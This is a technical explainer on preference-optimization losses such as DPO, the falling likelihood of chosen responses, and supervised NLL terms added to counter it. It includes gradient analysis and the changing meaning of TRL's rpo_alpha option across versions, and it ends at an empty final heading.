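# Supervised likelihood terms added to preference losses: RPO alpha, ORPO lambda and related weights

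## Preference losses and the falling likelihood of chosen responses

Preference tuning comes late in a language model's training, when the model can already write fluently and follow instructions. Developers take pairs of answers to the same prompt, one labelled better than the other, and adjust the model's parameters so that it favours answers of the better kind. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) is the standard simple method, and it has many variants. Training on preference losses can lower the likelihood of the answers labelled better, so practitioners often add an ordinary supervised loss that raises it. Training libraries expose the weight on this loss under names such as rpo_alpha, pref_ftx, cpo_alpha and sft_loss_weight, and one method, ORPO (Odds Ratio Preference Optimization), has the loss built in.

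### Likelihoods and the reference model

Each entry in a preference dataset contains a prompt $x$, a chosen response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_l$. In the original recipe from *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023), a model generates two answers to the prompt and human labellers pick the better one. A strong language model can also choose between them.

A language model produces text one token at a time (a token is a word or a piece of one) and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Multiplying the probabilities of a response's tokens gives the probability of the whole response. Taking logarithms turns that product into a sum:

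$$\log \pi(y \mid x) = \sum_{t} \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $\pi$ is the model, $y_{<t}$ is the tokens before position $t$, and the result is the summed log-probability. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, and a drop of one nat means that the response has become about 2.7 times less likely. Some training code divides the sum by the number of tokens to get an average, as *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (Yuan, 2026) does throughout. A 100-token response in which every token has probability 0.5 has a summed log-probability of −69.3 nats and an average of −0.69. Doubling its length to 200 tokens, with the same probability per token, doubles the sum to −138.6 and leaves the average unchanged.

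Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to reproduce example answers. Its loss is the negative log-likelihood (NLL) of the example answer, $-\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$, where $\theta$ are the parameters being trained. This loss falls only when the example answer becomes more likely.

Preference tuning usually starts from a model that has been through SFT. DPO keeps a frozen copy of that model, the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, as a baseline. Where no SFT model exists, Rafailov and colleagues make one by fitting a model to the chosen responses in the preference data.

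### The DPO loss

Before DPO, developers trained a separate reward model on the human judgements and then used reinforcement learning to raise the reward, with a penalty for drifting away from the reference model. Rafailov and colleagues showed that a single loss on the preference pairs has the same optimum:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,(\Delta_w - \Delta_l)\big), \qquad \Delta_i = \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i \mid x)$$

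$\Delta_w$ is the change in the chosen response's log-probability since the start of training, in nats, and $\Delta_l$ is the same for the rejected response. Multiplying each by $\beta$ gives that response's implicit reward. The reward margin is the chosen response's implicit reward minus the rejected one's, and the logistic function $\sigma(t) = 1/(1+e^{-t})$ converts this margin into the probability that the chosen response would be preferred to the rejected one.

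In the derivation, $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty for drifting from the reference model. In the loss, the margin is $\beta$ times the gap between the two responses' log-ratios to the reference. A margin of 1.5 requires a gap of 15 nats when $\beta$ is 0.1, and 150 nats when $\beta$ is 0.01. A large $\beta$ therefore lets the loss become small while the model is still close to the reference.

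The formula depends on the two changes only through their difference. The following values, worked out for $\beta = 0.1$, show what that permits.

| Change in chosen (nats) | Change in rejected (nats) | Reward margin | DPO loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.693 |
| +5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.474 |
| +5 | −10 | 1.5 | 0.201 |
| −5 | −20 | 1.5 | 0.201 |

In the last row, the chosen response has become about 148 times less likely, yet the loss has fallen from 0.693 to 0.201. The loss is the same in the row above, where the chosen response became 148 times more likely, and higher in the second row, where the chosen response became more likely and the rejected one did not change. Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025) point out in *Rethinking DPO* that a model can drive the loss to its minimum by pushing the rejected response's probability to zero, whatever probability the chosen response keeps.

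### The fall in practice

Pal, Karkhanis and colleagues (2024), in *Smaug*, gave an early report of the problem, with an analysis of why it happens and a proposed fix. Their loss, DPO-Positive (DPOP), subtracts a penalty from the reward margin whenever the chosen response drops below its reference likelihood. As Cho and colleagues write it, with $r_\theta(y)$ for the implicit reward, the loss becomes

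$$-\log \sigma\left(r_\theta(y_w) - r_\theta(y_l) - \lambda \max(0, -r_\theta(y_w))\right)$$

Pal and colleagues used large whole-number values of $\lambda$, from 5 to 500, according to *Understanding the Logic of Direct Preference Alignment through Logic* (2024). Even the smallest of these gives the last row of the table a penalty of 2.5, which lowers the margin from 1.5 to −1.0 and raises the loss to 1.31, well above its starting value. Cho and colleagues object that the penalty only partly solves the problem, because it vanishes once the chosen response is back at its reference likelihood, and the loss can still reach its optimum by lowering the likelihood of the rejected response alone.

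Falling likelihood has since become the expected outcome. According to the *DPO Trainer* documentation for TRL, Hugging Face's open-source library for this kind of training, DPO typically widens the margin by making the dispreferred completion less likely rather than by making the preferred one more likely. TRL logs the log-probability of chosen responses separately from the reward margin, so users can watch for a fall that the margin curve alone would not show.

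*Gradient-Gated DPO* (Mouiche and Bahi, 2026) reports a case close to the arithmetic above. It trained Pythia-410M, a small open model, on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness preference data. The log-likelihood of the chosen responses fell by 11.90 nats on average and that of the rejected ones by 26.35, so the gap between them grew by 14.45. The log-likelihood of the model's single most probable output rose by 5.85 nats.

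The likelihood of chosen responses tends to keep falling with more training. In *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct with DPO for four epochs (passes through the data) on a dataset of Reddit summaries. Of the chosen summaries whose probability dropped in the first epoch, 99.63% became less probable again in each of the next three.

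Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, named the phenomenon likelihood displacement. By their definition, displacement has occurred if the average log-probability of the chosen responses is lower after training than before, even though the preference loss has fallen. Others use the term more loosely. In the vision-language experiments of *ACPO* (2026), the chosen reward under DPO rose early, declined after about a thousand steps and ended near +2, while the rejected reward fell to −25. *ACPO* treats the decline as displacement, but a reward of +2 means that the chosen responses were still more likely than at the start. A late decline is therefore weaker evidence of displacement than a final value below the reference, and readers need to check which of the two a report of "displacement" refers to.

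### Explanations for the fall

A DPO update does push the chosen response up and the rejected one down, so the fall needs explaining. One answer is that nobody should have expected anything else. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, start from an identity about responses that the reference model itself would generate:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right] = -\beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi_\theta)$$

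The left side is the average implicit reward of the reference model's own responses. The right side contains the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are and is zero when they are identical and positive otherwise. So once training changes the model at all, this average must be negative.

A fall in the average log-ratio does not by itself mean that the chosen response becomes less likely. Suppose the reference model gives answer A a probability of 0.6 and answer B 0.4, and training moves them to 0.9 and 0.1. The average log-ratio, weighted by the reference probabilities, is −0.31, even though A has become more likely. Rafailov and colleagues acknowledge this and explain the fall in the chosen responses' likelihood using the common recipe described earlier, in which developers first fine-tune the reference model on those responses. The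 chosen responses are then roughly what that model generates, so the average that must fall is an average over them. In other words, SFT has already raised their likelihood about as far as it can, and almost any further change to the model lowers it.

In a test on Pythia 2.8B with Reddit summaries, DPO after SFT on the chosen summaries lowered the implicit rewards of both chosen and rejected responses, while the margin between them grew. Without the SFT stage, the average reward showed little trend and the chosen rewards stayed above zero.

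The argument holds to the extent that the reference model matches the distribution of chosen responses, which a short round of SFT achieves only roughly. The argument also doesn't predict how far the likelihood will fall. *MaPPO* (2025) summarises it as showing that DPO inevitably lowers the chosen likelihood, which is stronger than the original claim.

The likelihood of chosen responses can also fall without prior SFT. Razin and colleagues found this in base models that had skipped the SFT stage, and even when they trained on one prompt with single-token answers. Pipano and colleagues used Meta's general instruction-tuned Llama model without first fine-tuning it on the chosen summaries, and the likelihood of those summaries still dropped.

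Razin and colleagues attribute the fall in the chosen response's likelihood mainly to similarity between the two responses. A language model represents text internally as vectors, called embeddings, and scores each candidate token by how well its output vector matches the current embedding. An update on a pair moves the embedding along the difference between the chosen and rejected tokens' output vectors. When the two vectors are alike, most of what they share cancels out. The remainder may have little to do with the chosen token and may point towards a third token, whose probability then rises while the chosen token's falls. For longer responses, they derive a similarity score from the model's embeddings. On two standard preference datasets, this score identified the training pairs that contributed most to the fall, while other similarity measures did not.

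For this reason, training on mathematical data is especially likely to lower the likelihood of chosen responses. Mao, Li and colleagues (2024) point out in *As Simple as Fine-tuning* that a right and a wrong solution can differ in a single token. If the model gives the right token a probability of 0.8 and the wrong one 0.05, the log-probabilities of the two solutions differ by only 2.8 nats, or 0.28 after multiplication by a $\beta$ of 0.1. The loss is then still close to its starting value, and training continues to lower the probability of the rejected solution, including nearly all the text it shares with the chosen one.

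Ren and Sutherland (2025) offer a further explanation, which they call the squeezing effect. Lowering the probability of an already improbable response takes probability from almost every other output and moves it to the one the model already favoured most. The gain of 5.85 nats for the top output in Mouiche and Bahi's run fits this pattern. These explanations are compatible. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) surveys them along with others, such as limited model capacity, and interprets the evidence of Razin and colleagues as suggesting that pairs of similar responses contribute more than the other causes.

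### Where the lost probability goes

The probabilities of all possible responses to a prompt sum to one, so if the chosen and rejected responses both lose probability, it must go to responses outside the dataset, which nobody has judged. Razin and colleagues call the outcome benign when the responses that gain probability are as good as the chosen one, for instance when they paraphrase it, and catastrophic when they are much worse.

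In small experiments that trained models to agree or disagree with a statement in one token, the preferred response lost probability sometimes to harmless variants and sometimes to answers with the opposite meaning. When Llama-3-8B learned to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to as low as 0.03, but mostly lower-case and differently spaced versions of "yes" replaced it. When OLMo-1B learned to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01 and forms of "Yes" gained. The same harmful shift occurred at a larger scale in safety training. After Llama-3-8B-Instruct was trained on pairs meant to make it refuse unsafe requests, its refusal rate on a standard test set dropped from 74.4% to 33.4%, because probability had moved from the preferred refusals to compliant answers.

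Reasoning tasks are also vulnerable because only a few responses to a mathematics problem are correct, so probability taken from a correct solution is likely to go to a wrong one. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* cites four earlier papers that found that DPO made models worse at mathematics and reasoning.

The link between falling likelihood and worse output is less certain for open-ended writing. In the summarisation runs of Pipano and colleagues, with GPT-4 as judge, the DPO model beat its own starting point 51.8% of the time after one epoch, 45.0% after two and 34.7% after four. Their alternative loss, under which chosen likelihoods fell much less, stayed near 51% throughout. Lower chosen likelihood went with a lower win rate, but the two losses also differ in other ways, so we can't tell from this comparison what caused the decline. The results do suggest that a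 moderate fall can be harmless, since DPO's chosen likelihoods were already dropping in the first epoch, when its win rate was highest.

### Adding the supervised term

The most direct remedy is to put the supervised loss back in:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{pref}} + \lambda \left(-\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)\right)$$

$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pref}}$ is DPO or any other preference loss, the second term is the NLL of the chosen response, and $\lambda$ is its weight, which some papers write as $\alpha$. Unlike the DPOP penalty, the supervised term is outside the logistic function and stays active even when the chosen response is more likely under the policy than under the reference model. Yuan used this form with a weight of 0.5 and saw the chosen reward stay roughly flat, but did not run a control without the term.

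The effect of a given $\lambda$ depends on whether the code sums the NLL over tokens or averages it. In the last row of the table, the log-likelihood of the chosen response fell by 5 nats and the DPO loss improved by 0.49. With a summed NLL, a weight of 0.1 adds 0.5 to the total loss, just enough to cancel that improvement. If the code averages over tokens and the response is 100 tokens long, the NLL rises by only 0.05, so even with a weight of 1 the total loss still falls by 0.44.

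## What the supervised term does to each training step

Each training step changes the model's parameters in the direction that lowers the loss fastest, so the supervised term's influence depends on how its gradient compares with that of the preference loss.

### The combined gradient

Let $m$ be the reward margin, and let $g_w$ and $g_l$ be the gradients of the summed log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses:

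$$g_w = \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x), \qquad g_l = \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)$$

Each is the direction in parameter space that raises the response's likelihood fastest. The reference model never changes, so its terms drop out and the gradient of the margin is $\beta(g_w - g_l)$. The derivative of $-\log \sigma(m)$ with respect to $m$ is $-\sigma(-m)$. By the chain rule,

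$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -a\,(g_w - g_l), \qquad a = \beta\,\sigma(-m)$$

Training moves against the gradient, so a DPO step pushes the chosen response up and the rejected response down with the same coefficient, $a$.

The gradient of a summed NLL is $-g_w$, and averaging divides it by the number of tokens in the chosen response, $|y_w|$. Adding the supervised term with weight $\alpha$ gives

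$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L} = -(a + b)\,g_w + a\,g_l, \qquad b = \begin{cases} \alpha & \text{(summed NLL)} \\ \alpha / |y_w| & \text{(averaged NLL)} \end{cases}$$

The supervised term increases the gradient coefficient on the chosen response and leaves the coefficient on the rejected one unchanged. It adds almost no computation, because DPO already needs the chosen log-probability. Cho and colleagues found that training a small model took 6 hours 10 minutes with DPO and 6 hours 12 minutes with the term added.

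### Relative weight

The relative weight of the supervised term is $b/a$, its coefficient on the chosen log-probability divided by DPO's. Since $1/\sigma(-m) = 1 + e^m$,

$$\frac{b}{a} = \frac{b}{\beta}\,(1 + e^{m})$$

At the start of training, the model and the reference model are identical, so every pair has a margin of zero (*Smaller Models, Better Rejects*, 2026) and $a$ equals $\beta/2$. Kruzhilov (2026) checked this on a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model in *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO*. The size of the first gradient, divided by $\beta$, stayed constant to within about 2% over a twentyfold range of $\beta$.

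With a $\beta$ of 0.1, a chosen response of 200 tokens and an $\alpha$ of 1, $a$ starts at 0.05. An averaged NLL gives a $b$ of 0.005 and a relative weight of 0.1, so the supervised pull is a tenth of DPO's. A summed NLL gives a $b$ of 1 and a relative weight of 20. The relative weights differ by a factor of 200, the length of the response, even though $\alpha$ is the same. Some libraries average the NLL and others sum it.

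| Reward margin | DPO's coefficient $a$ | Relative weight, averaged NLL | Relative weight, summed NLL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0500 | 0.10 | 20 |
| 1 | 0.0269 | 0.19 | 37 |
| 2 | 0.0119 | 0.42 | 84 |
| 2.94 | 0.0050 | 1.0 | 199 |
| 4 | 0.0018 | 2.8 | 556 |
| 6 | 0.00025 | 20 | 4,044 |

DPO's pull fades as the margin grows, because the logistic function flattens once the model clearly separates the two responses. The supervised pull doesn't fade, because $b$ is the same at every margin. With averaging, the two pulls on the chosen response are equal at a margin of about 2.9, or a gap of 29 nats at this $\beta$. The gap of 14.45 nats in Mouiche and Bahi's run would correspond to a margin of 1.4 and a relative weight of about 0.26. By a margin of 6, the averaged term has the same relative weight that the summed term had at the start.

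The shift happens separately for each pair. In a batch late in training, the pairs that the model already separates by a wide margin have in effect become supervised examples, while the DPO term still contributes a large gradient for the pairs that the model ranks wrongly.

The relative weight also depends on response length if the supervised term is averaged over tokens, but not if it is summed. With averaging, a chosen response of 50 tokens in the same example would start with a relative weight of 0.4, and one of 1,000 tokens with 0.02, so the term counters DPO's pull far more strongly on short responses than on long ones.

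The supervised term's relative weight also depends on $\beta$, even when $\alpha$ is fixed. Lowering $\beta$ from 0.1 to 0.01 cuts DPO's initial coefficient to 0.005 and raises the averaged term's initial relative weight from 0.1 to 1. Kruzhilov found that at very small $\beta$ the DPO gradient becomes too weak to move the model much. A supervised term of fixed weight would not weaken with it, so it would dominate the updates from the first step.

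Shifting the balance towards the chosen response late in training may have a drawback. In *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained Pythia-2.8B with DPO and measured, at successive checkpoints, whether each of DPO's two pushes moved the model towards the answers it would give at the end of training. On prompts from a dataset not used in training, the push on chosen responses did so early in the run, and the push on rejected responses did so later. A supervised term strengthens the push on chosen responses mainly in that later period. They did not train with a supervised term, and a model's final answers are not necessarily good, so the result is mainly a reason to test models trained with one on unfamiliar prompts.

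### When the chosen response gains likelihood

For a small step with learning rate $\eta$, the change in a log-probability is approximately the inner product of its gradient with the step:

$$\Delta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) \approx \eta\left[(a+b)\,\|g_w\|^2 - a\,\langle g_w, g_l\rangle\right]$$

$$\Delta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x) \approx \eta\left[(a+b)\,\langle g_w, g_l\rangle - a\,\|g_l\|^2\right]$$

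The inner product $\langle g_w, g_l\rangle$ is large when a change that raises one response also raises the other. Rearranging the first line gives the condition for the chosen response to become more likely:

$$\frac{\langle g_w, g_l\rangle}{\|g_w\|^2} < 1 + \frac{b}{a}$$

DPO alone has a threshold of 1. The left side equals $\|g_l\|/\|g_w\|$ times the cosine of the angle between the two gradients. Because a cosine never exceeds 1, DPO can lower the chosen response's likelihood only if the rejected response has the longer gradient.

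Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024) derived this condition for a broad family of preference losses in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*. They use the term "gradient entanglement" for the way the change in each response's likelihood depends on the other's gradient, which tends to make the two likelihoods rise or fall together. The right side of their version has the ratio of the loss's coefficients on the two log-probabilities, which is $1 + b/a$ for DPO with a supervised term. In their experiments, the rejected response's gradient was often longer, which fits the common pattern of both likelihoods falling.

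They also point out a price. The rejected response becomes less likely only if

$$\frac{\langle g_w, g_l\rangle}{\|g_l\|^2} < \frac{1}{1 + b/a}$$

so whatever loosens the condition on the chosen response tightens the one on the rejected response by the same factor. Suppose the cosine is 0.8 and the rejected gradient is 1.5 times as long as the chosen one. The left side of the chosen condition is then 1.2 and that of the rejected condition 0.53. Keeping $\beta$ at 0.1, $\alpha$ at 1 and the length at 200 tokens, a single step changes the log-probabilities as follows, in thousandths of $\eta\|g_w\|^2$.

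| Loss | Reward margin | Change in chosen | Change in rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO alone | 0 | −10 | −53 |
| DPO + averaged NLL | 0 | −5 | −47 |
| DPO + averaged NLL | 2 | +2.6 | −6.5 |
| DPO + averaged NLL | 4 | +4.6 | +4.1 |
| DPO + summed NLL | 0 | +990 | +1,148 |

At the start, the averaged term only halves the fall in the chosen response's likelihood. Once the margin passes 1.1, the chosen response's likelihood rises, and once it passes 2.8, the rejected response's likelihood rises too. The chosen response's likelihood rises while the rejected response's falls only between these margins, where the relative weight is between 0.2 and 0.875. Yuan and colleagues propose staying in this range by scaling both gradients to the same length. For this pair, that gives the same balance as a relative weight of 0.5.

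A purely supervised step raises the chosen log-probability in proportion to $\|g_w\|^2$ and the rejected one in proportion to $\langle g_w, g_l\rangle$. DPO lowers the chosen log-probability exactly when the second quantity is larger. On those pairs, which most need the supervised term, the summed term raises the rejected response more than the chosen one, so the margin shrinks when that term dominates the step.

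### How far the condition holds

The derivation assumes a single pair, plain gradient descent and a small step. Real training averages gradients over a batch, so each response's likelihood also depends on the gradients of the other pairs. Most runs also use AdamW, which rescales each parameter's update according to the recent size of its gradients. Kruzhilov observes that this rescaling can hide much of the effect of $\beta$ on step size. The ratio of $b$ to $a$ still matters, because AdamW rescales the gradient after the two parts are added. But the rescaling gives some parameters more influence than others, which changes the inner products, so an actual run may cross the threshold earlier or later than the formula predicts.

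The evidence on the first-order approximation is mixed. Wang and colleagues compared first-order estimates with the actual effect of single DPO updates on the likelihood of the model's final answers, and found a squared correlation close to 1. So the estimates track the size of the changes, but near the threshold the sign matters more, and a small constant error could flip the sign of an estimate.

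Yuan and colleagues trained GPT-2 small, after SFT, to label the sentiment of short messages. In one dataset the two responses were the single words "Positive" and "Negative", and in others both continued with the same words, such as "sentiment based on my judgement". The chosen response became more likely in the single-word case but less likely when the responses shared an ending, and the longer ending produced the larger drop. The inner product between the two responses' gradients also grew with the length of the ending, as the theory predicts. However, the gradients met the condition for the chosen response to become more likely even in the cases where it became less likely. Yuan and colleagues suggest that the approximation is too loose to locate the threshold exactly.

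Their proof that single-token responses behave well also covers only the case where training changes the model's last layer and leaves the embeddings beneath it fixed. Razin and colleagues saw preferred single-token answers lose probability, and they attribute the drop to changes in those embeddings.

The direction of the supervised term's effect is better supported than the exact threshold. Yuan and colleagues trained Mistral 7B and Llama-3 8B on Reddit summaries. The chosen and rejected log-probabilities both fell under DPO, but the chosen log-probability rose consistently under CPO, RRHF and SLiC-HF, which include a supervised term, when that term's weight was 1. These three methods also use different preference losses from DPO, so the supervised term may not account for the whole difference.

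### The objection in *Rethinking DPO*

Cho and colleagues argue that an $\alpha$ large enough to fix DPO also makes the NLL term dominate the update, so the model drifts away from the reference model. They write the coefficient on the chosen log-probability as $\beta\sigma(-m) + \alpha$. The first term shrinks towards zero during training, while $\alpha$ stays constant. With the common settings $\beta = 0.1$ and $\alpha = 1$, the supervised term is at least 10 times as large as DPO's.

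The factor of 10 is correct for a summed NLL, because $\sigma(-m)$ is below 1 and so DPO's coefficient is below 0.1. With an averaged NLL and 200 tokens, the ratio starts at 0.1 and does not reach 10 until the margin is about 5.3. Cho and colleagues built their code on TRL and do not state which form it uses. But in the plots of their published version, the NLL stays between 0 and 4 while chosen log-probabilities extend down to about −500, so the logged NLL must be an average. If the training loss used the same quantity, the factor of 10 did not apply to the early part of their runs.

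The paper illustrates the sensitivity to $\alpha$ with contour maps of the loss against the probabilities of the two responses, for a reference model that gives the chosen response 0.4 and the rejected one 0.1. At an $\alpha$ of 0.01 or 0.1, the map resembles DPO's, and the loss falls mainly as the rejected probability falls. At 1, the loss falls towards a high chosen probability and a low rejected one, as intended. At 10, the supervised term dominates, and reducing the loss would take the model far from the reference.

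The pattern follows from the gradient. At the reference point, with a $\beta$ of 0.1, the loss falls at a rate of 0.5 as the rejected probability falls. It falls at a rate of $(0.05 + \alpha)/0.4$ as the chosen probability rises, which is 0.15, 0.38, 2.6 and 25 for the four weights. The steepest descent therefore switches from mainly lowering the rejected probability to mainly raising the chosen one between an $\alpha$ of 0.1 and 1. The maps treat each response as one event with a single probability, which matches a summed NLL. They do not show how a weight of 1 on an averaged NLL affects a response of several hundred tokens.

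Even a small $\alpha$ also changes the location of the minimum, though this is hard to see in the maps. When the rejected probability is zero, DPO's loss no longer depends on the chosen probability, but with any positive $\alpha$ the total loss does, because $-\alpha \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)$ still falls as the chosen response becomes more likely. The slope is gentle when $\alpha$ is small, but it still leads to a minimum where the chosen probability is one.

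### Measurements behind the objection

Cho and colleagues tested the argument on a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model. They trained it for 100 epochs on 1% of UltraFeedback, a dataset of AI-rated responses to varied prompts, with $\alpha$ set to 1. Under DPO, the log-probabilities of both the chosen and rejected responses fell. With the supervised term, the probability of the chosen response rose towards 100% and that of the rejected response fell towards zero, which they interpreted as over-optimization.

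In their measurements, the KL divergence from the reference model was 372 for DPO, 347 for DPO with the supervised term, and 240 for DPOP. Adding the term to DPO left the model slightly closer to the reference, though still far from it, so these results do not show that the term caused extra drift. Heavy memorization is unsurprising after so many passes over so little data, and few developers train this way.

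The outputs suggest damage. Asked to solve $X^2 + 3 = 12$, the model trained with the supervised term produced a long run of meaningless fractions, and the DPO model kept repeating one line of algebra. The DPOP model wrote fluently but gave the wrong answer, 0.8.

Cho and colleagues' own alternative, Bounded DPO (BDPO), limits what the loss can gain from the rejected response. It replaces the rejected response's probability in the DPO formula with a mixture of the trained and reference models:

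$$\pi_{\text{mix}}(y_l \mid x) = \lambda\,\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x) + (1-\lambda)\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)$$

The mixture cannot fall below $(1-\lambda)$ times the reference probability. With the recommended $\lambda$ of 0.5 and a $\beta$ of 0.1, driving the rejected response's probability to zero adds at most 0.07 to the margin, and any further gain has to come from the chosen response. For a dataset of one pair and a loss that falls at every step, the chosen probability provably stays above $(1-\lambda)$ times its reference value, so at this $\lambda$ its log-probability can drop by no more than 0.69 nats.

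BDPO favours the chosen response much as a supervised term does. With a $\lambda$ of 0.5, its coefficient on the chosen log-probability starts at twice that on the rejected one, the same ratio as in DPO with a relative weight of 1. The ratio grows as the rejected response becomes less likely. But BDPO's push on the chosen response is still inside the logistic function, so it fades as the margin grows, whereas the supervised push stays at full strength. In the 100-epoch run, BDPO's divergence was 177, the lowest of the four.

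A toy experiment with four possible responses per prompt shows that the supervised term and BDPO can have similar effects. In the published results for one prompt, DPO cut the probability of the chosen response from 0.26 to 0.01 and raised that of an unlabelled response to 0.93. DPOP left the chosen response at 0.27, while the supervised term raised it to 0.48 and BDPO to 0.51.

On benchmarks BDPO came first throughout. IFEval tests whether a model follows explicit instructions, and GSM8K consists of school mathematics problems.

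| Benchmark and model | DPO | DPO + NLL | DPOP | BDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval, Qwen2.5-0.5B | 25.25 | 25.95 | 26.46 | 27.15 |
| IFEval, Qwen2.5-7B | 72.73 | 73.53 | 72.46 | 74.28 |
| IFEval, Llama 3.2 1B | 56.61 | 55.86 | 56.42 | 57.79 |
| GSM8K, Qwen2.5-0.5B | 27.45 | 26.91 | 29.04 | 29.95 |

On MT-Bench, where GPT-4 grades conversations, BDPO scored 4.04, DPO 3.45 and DPO with the supervised term 3.11. Cho and colleagues report that BDPO kept its lead after a parameter search for the other methods. However, they ran each configuration only once. IFEval has only 541 test items, so its scores have a sampling error of roughly two points. Adding the supervised term to DPO changed the IFEval score by less than one point in every comparison, sometimes up and sometimes down.

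### Small weights

The objection is that the NLL eventually dominates, and that a weight too small to dominate leaves DPO's fault in place. The first claim holds for every positive $\alpha$. When $b$ is below $\beta/2$, the NLL and DPO terms pull equally on the chosen response at a margin of $\ln(\beta/b - 1)$. With the NLL averaged over 200 tokens and a $\beta$ of 0.1, that margin is 2.9 at an $\alpha$ of 1, 5.3 at 0.1 and 7.6 at 0.01. Each tenfold cut in $\alpha$ therefore raises the margin by only about 2.3. A short run may still end before the NLL dominates, since a margin of 7.6 requires a gap of 76 nats.

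The second claim does not hold in general. To stop the chosen response from falling, the relative weight only has to exceed the ratio $\langle g_w, g_l\rangle / \|g_w\|^2$ minus 1. For the example pair, whose ratio is 1.2, a supervised pull just over one fifth of DPO's is enough. At the start of training, this takes a summed $\alpha$ slightly above 0.01 or an averaged $\alpha$ slightly above 2. The contour map still resembles DPO's at a summed $\alpha$ close to this threshold. The supervised term has to outweigh DPO only if the ratio exceeds 2, which requires a rejected gradient more than twice as long as the chosen one.

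*Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization* (2026) added a supervised term to DPO, tried weights from 0.01 to 0.5, and got the best score on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark of open-ended instructions, at 0.03. The paper's formula sums the NLL over tokens, but the reported magnitudes imply an average. At a weight of 0.5, the weighted supervised term was about as large as the DPO loss at the start of training, which is 0.69, so the NLL was about 1.4. If that were a sum, the model would have given the whole chosen response a probability of about one in four, which is implausibly high for a full response.

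With 200 tokens and a $\beta$ of 0.1, an averaged weight of 0.03 has an initial relative weight of 0.003, too little to change whether the chosen likelihood rises or falls except on pairs already at the threshold. Any larger effect would have to come later in training, from pairs with wide margins. *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization* compared the sizes of the two losses and capped its sweep at 0.5 so that the supervised term would not dominate. But under the same assumptions, the supervised gradient at that cap is initially only one twentieth of DPO's.

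## The RPO alpha weight in TRL

In TRL, the `rpo_alpha` option first multiplied the preference loss and later the supervised term. Recent versions have replaced it with a list of losses and a weight for each. The number a user sets is therefore not always the $\alpha$ of the formulas above, and a value copied from an old script or paper can have very different effects depending on the TRL version.

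### Two formulas under one name

The option arrived in the 0.9 series. The release notes in NewReleases' *pypi trl 0.9.3* list Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization, a method that Pang and colleagues published in 2024, among the losses newly available in TRL's DPO trainer. In the documentation for version 0.9.4, Hugging Face described the loss as the SFT loss on the chosen responses together with a weighted DPO loss, with rpo_alpha as the weight:

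$$\mathcal{L}_{0.9} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{NLL}} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}$$

Version 0.10.1 included a change titled "[RPO] use loss from v3 of paper", according to the release notes that NewReleases republished. The title suggests that TRL had followed an earlier version of the paper, with a different formula. In later documentation, Hugging Face described a weighted SFT loss together with the DPO loss, and gave 1.0 as the paper's suggested weight:

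$$\mathcal{L}_{0.10} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{NLL}}$$

The option kept its name, so a script written for version 0.9.4 could run unchanged after the upgrade and train with a different loss. Taking $\alpha$ out of the old formula shows how the two are related:

$$\mathcal{L}_{0.9} = \alpha\left(\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} + \tfrac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{NLL}}\right)$$

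The factor in front rescales the whole loss. AdamW largely cancels this rescaling, although the rescaling can affect how often gradient clipping takes effect. The balance between the two terms depends on the supervised weight inside the brackets, which is $1/\alpha$. An rpo_alpha of 0.1 in version 0.9.4 therefore gave the same balance as 10 in version 0.10.1.

The next table gives the supervised term's relative weight at the start of training under both formulas. It uses the earlier example, with a $\beta$ of 0.1, a chosen response of 200 tokens and an NLL averaged over those tokens.

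| rpo_alpha | Relative weight, version 0.9.4 | Relative weight, version 0.10.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 10 | 0.001 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 10 | 0.01 | 1 |

With rpo_alpha set to 0.1, the new formula reduced the relative weight by a factor of 100. For the example pair in the previous section, the first step makes the chosen response more likely if the relative weight exceeds 0.2, and the rejected one more likely too if it exceeds 0.875. The first step would therefore make both responses more likely under the old formula and less likely under the new one.

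The change also reversed the effect of tuning rpo_alpha. In version 0.9.4, lowering it strengthened the supervised term, and a value near zero came close to plain supervised fine-tuning. Lowering it in version 0.10.1 weakens that term, so a value near zero comes close to plain DPO. The two formulas give the same loss only at 1, the suggested value, so a paper that reports any other rpo_alpha needs to give the TRL version or write out the loss.

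### The replacement for rpo_alpha

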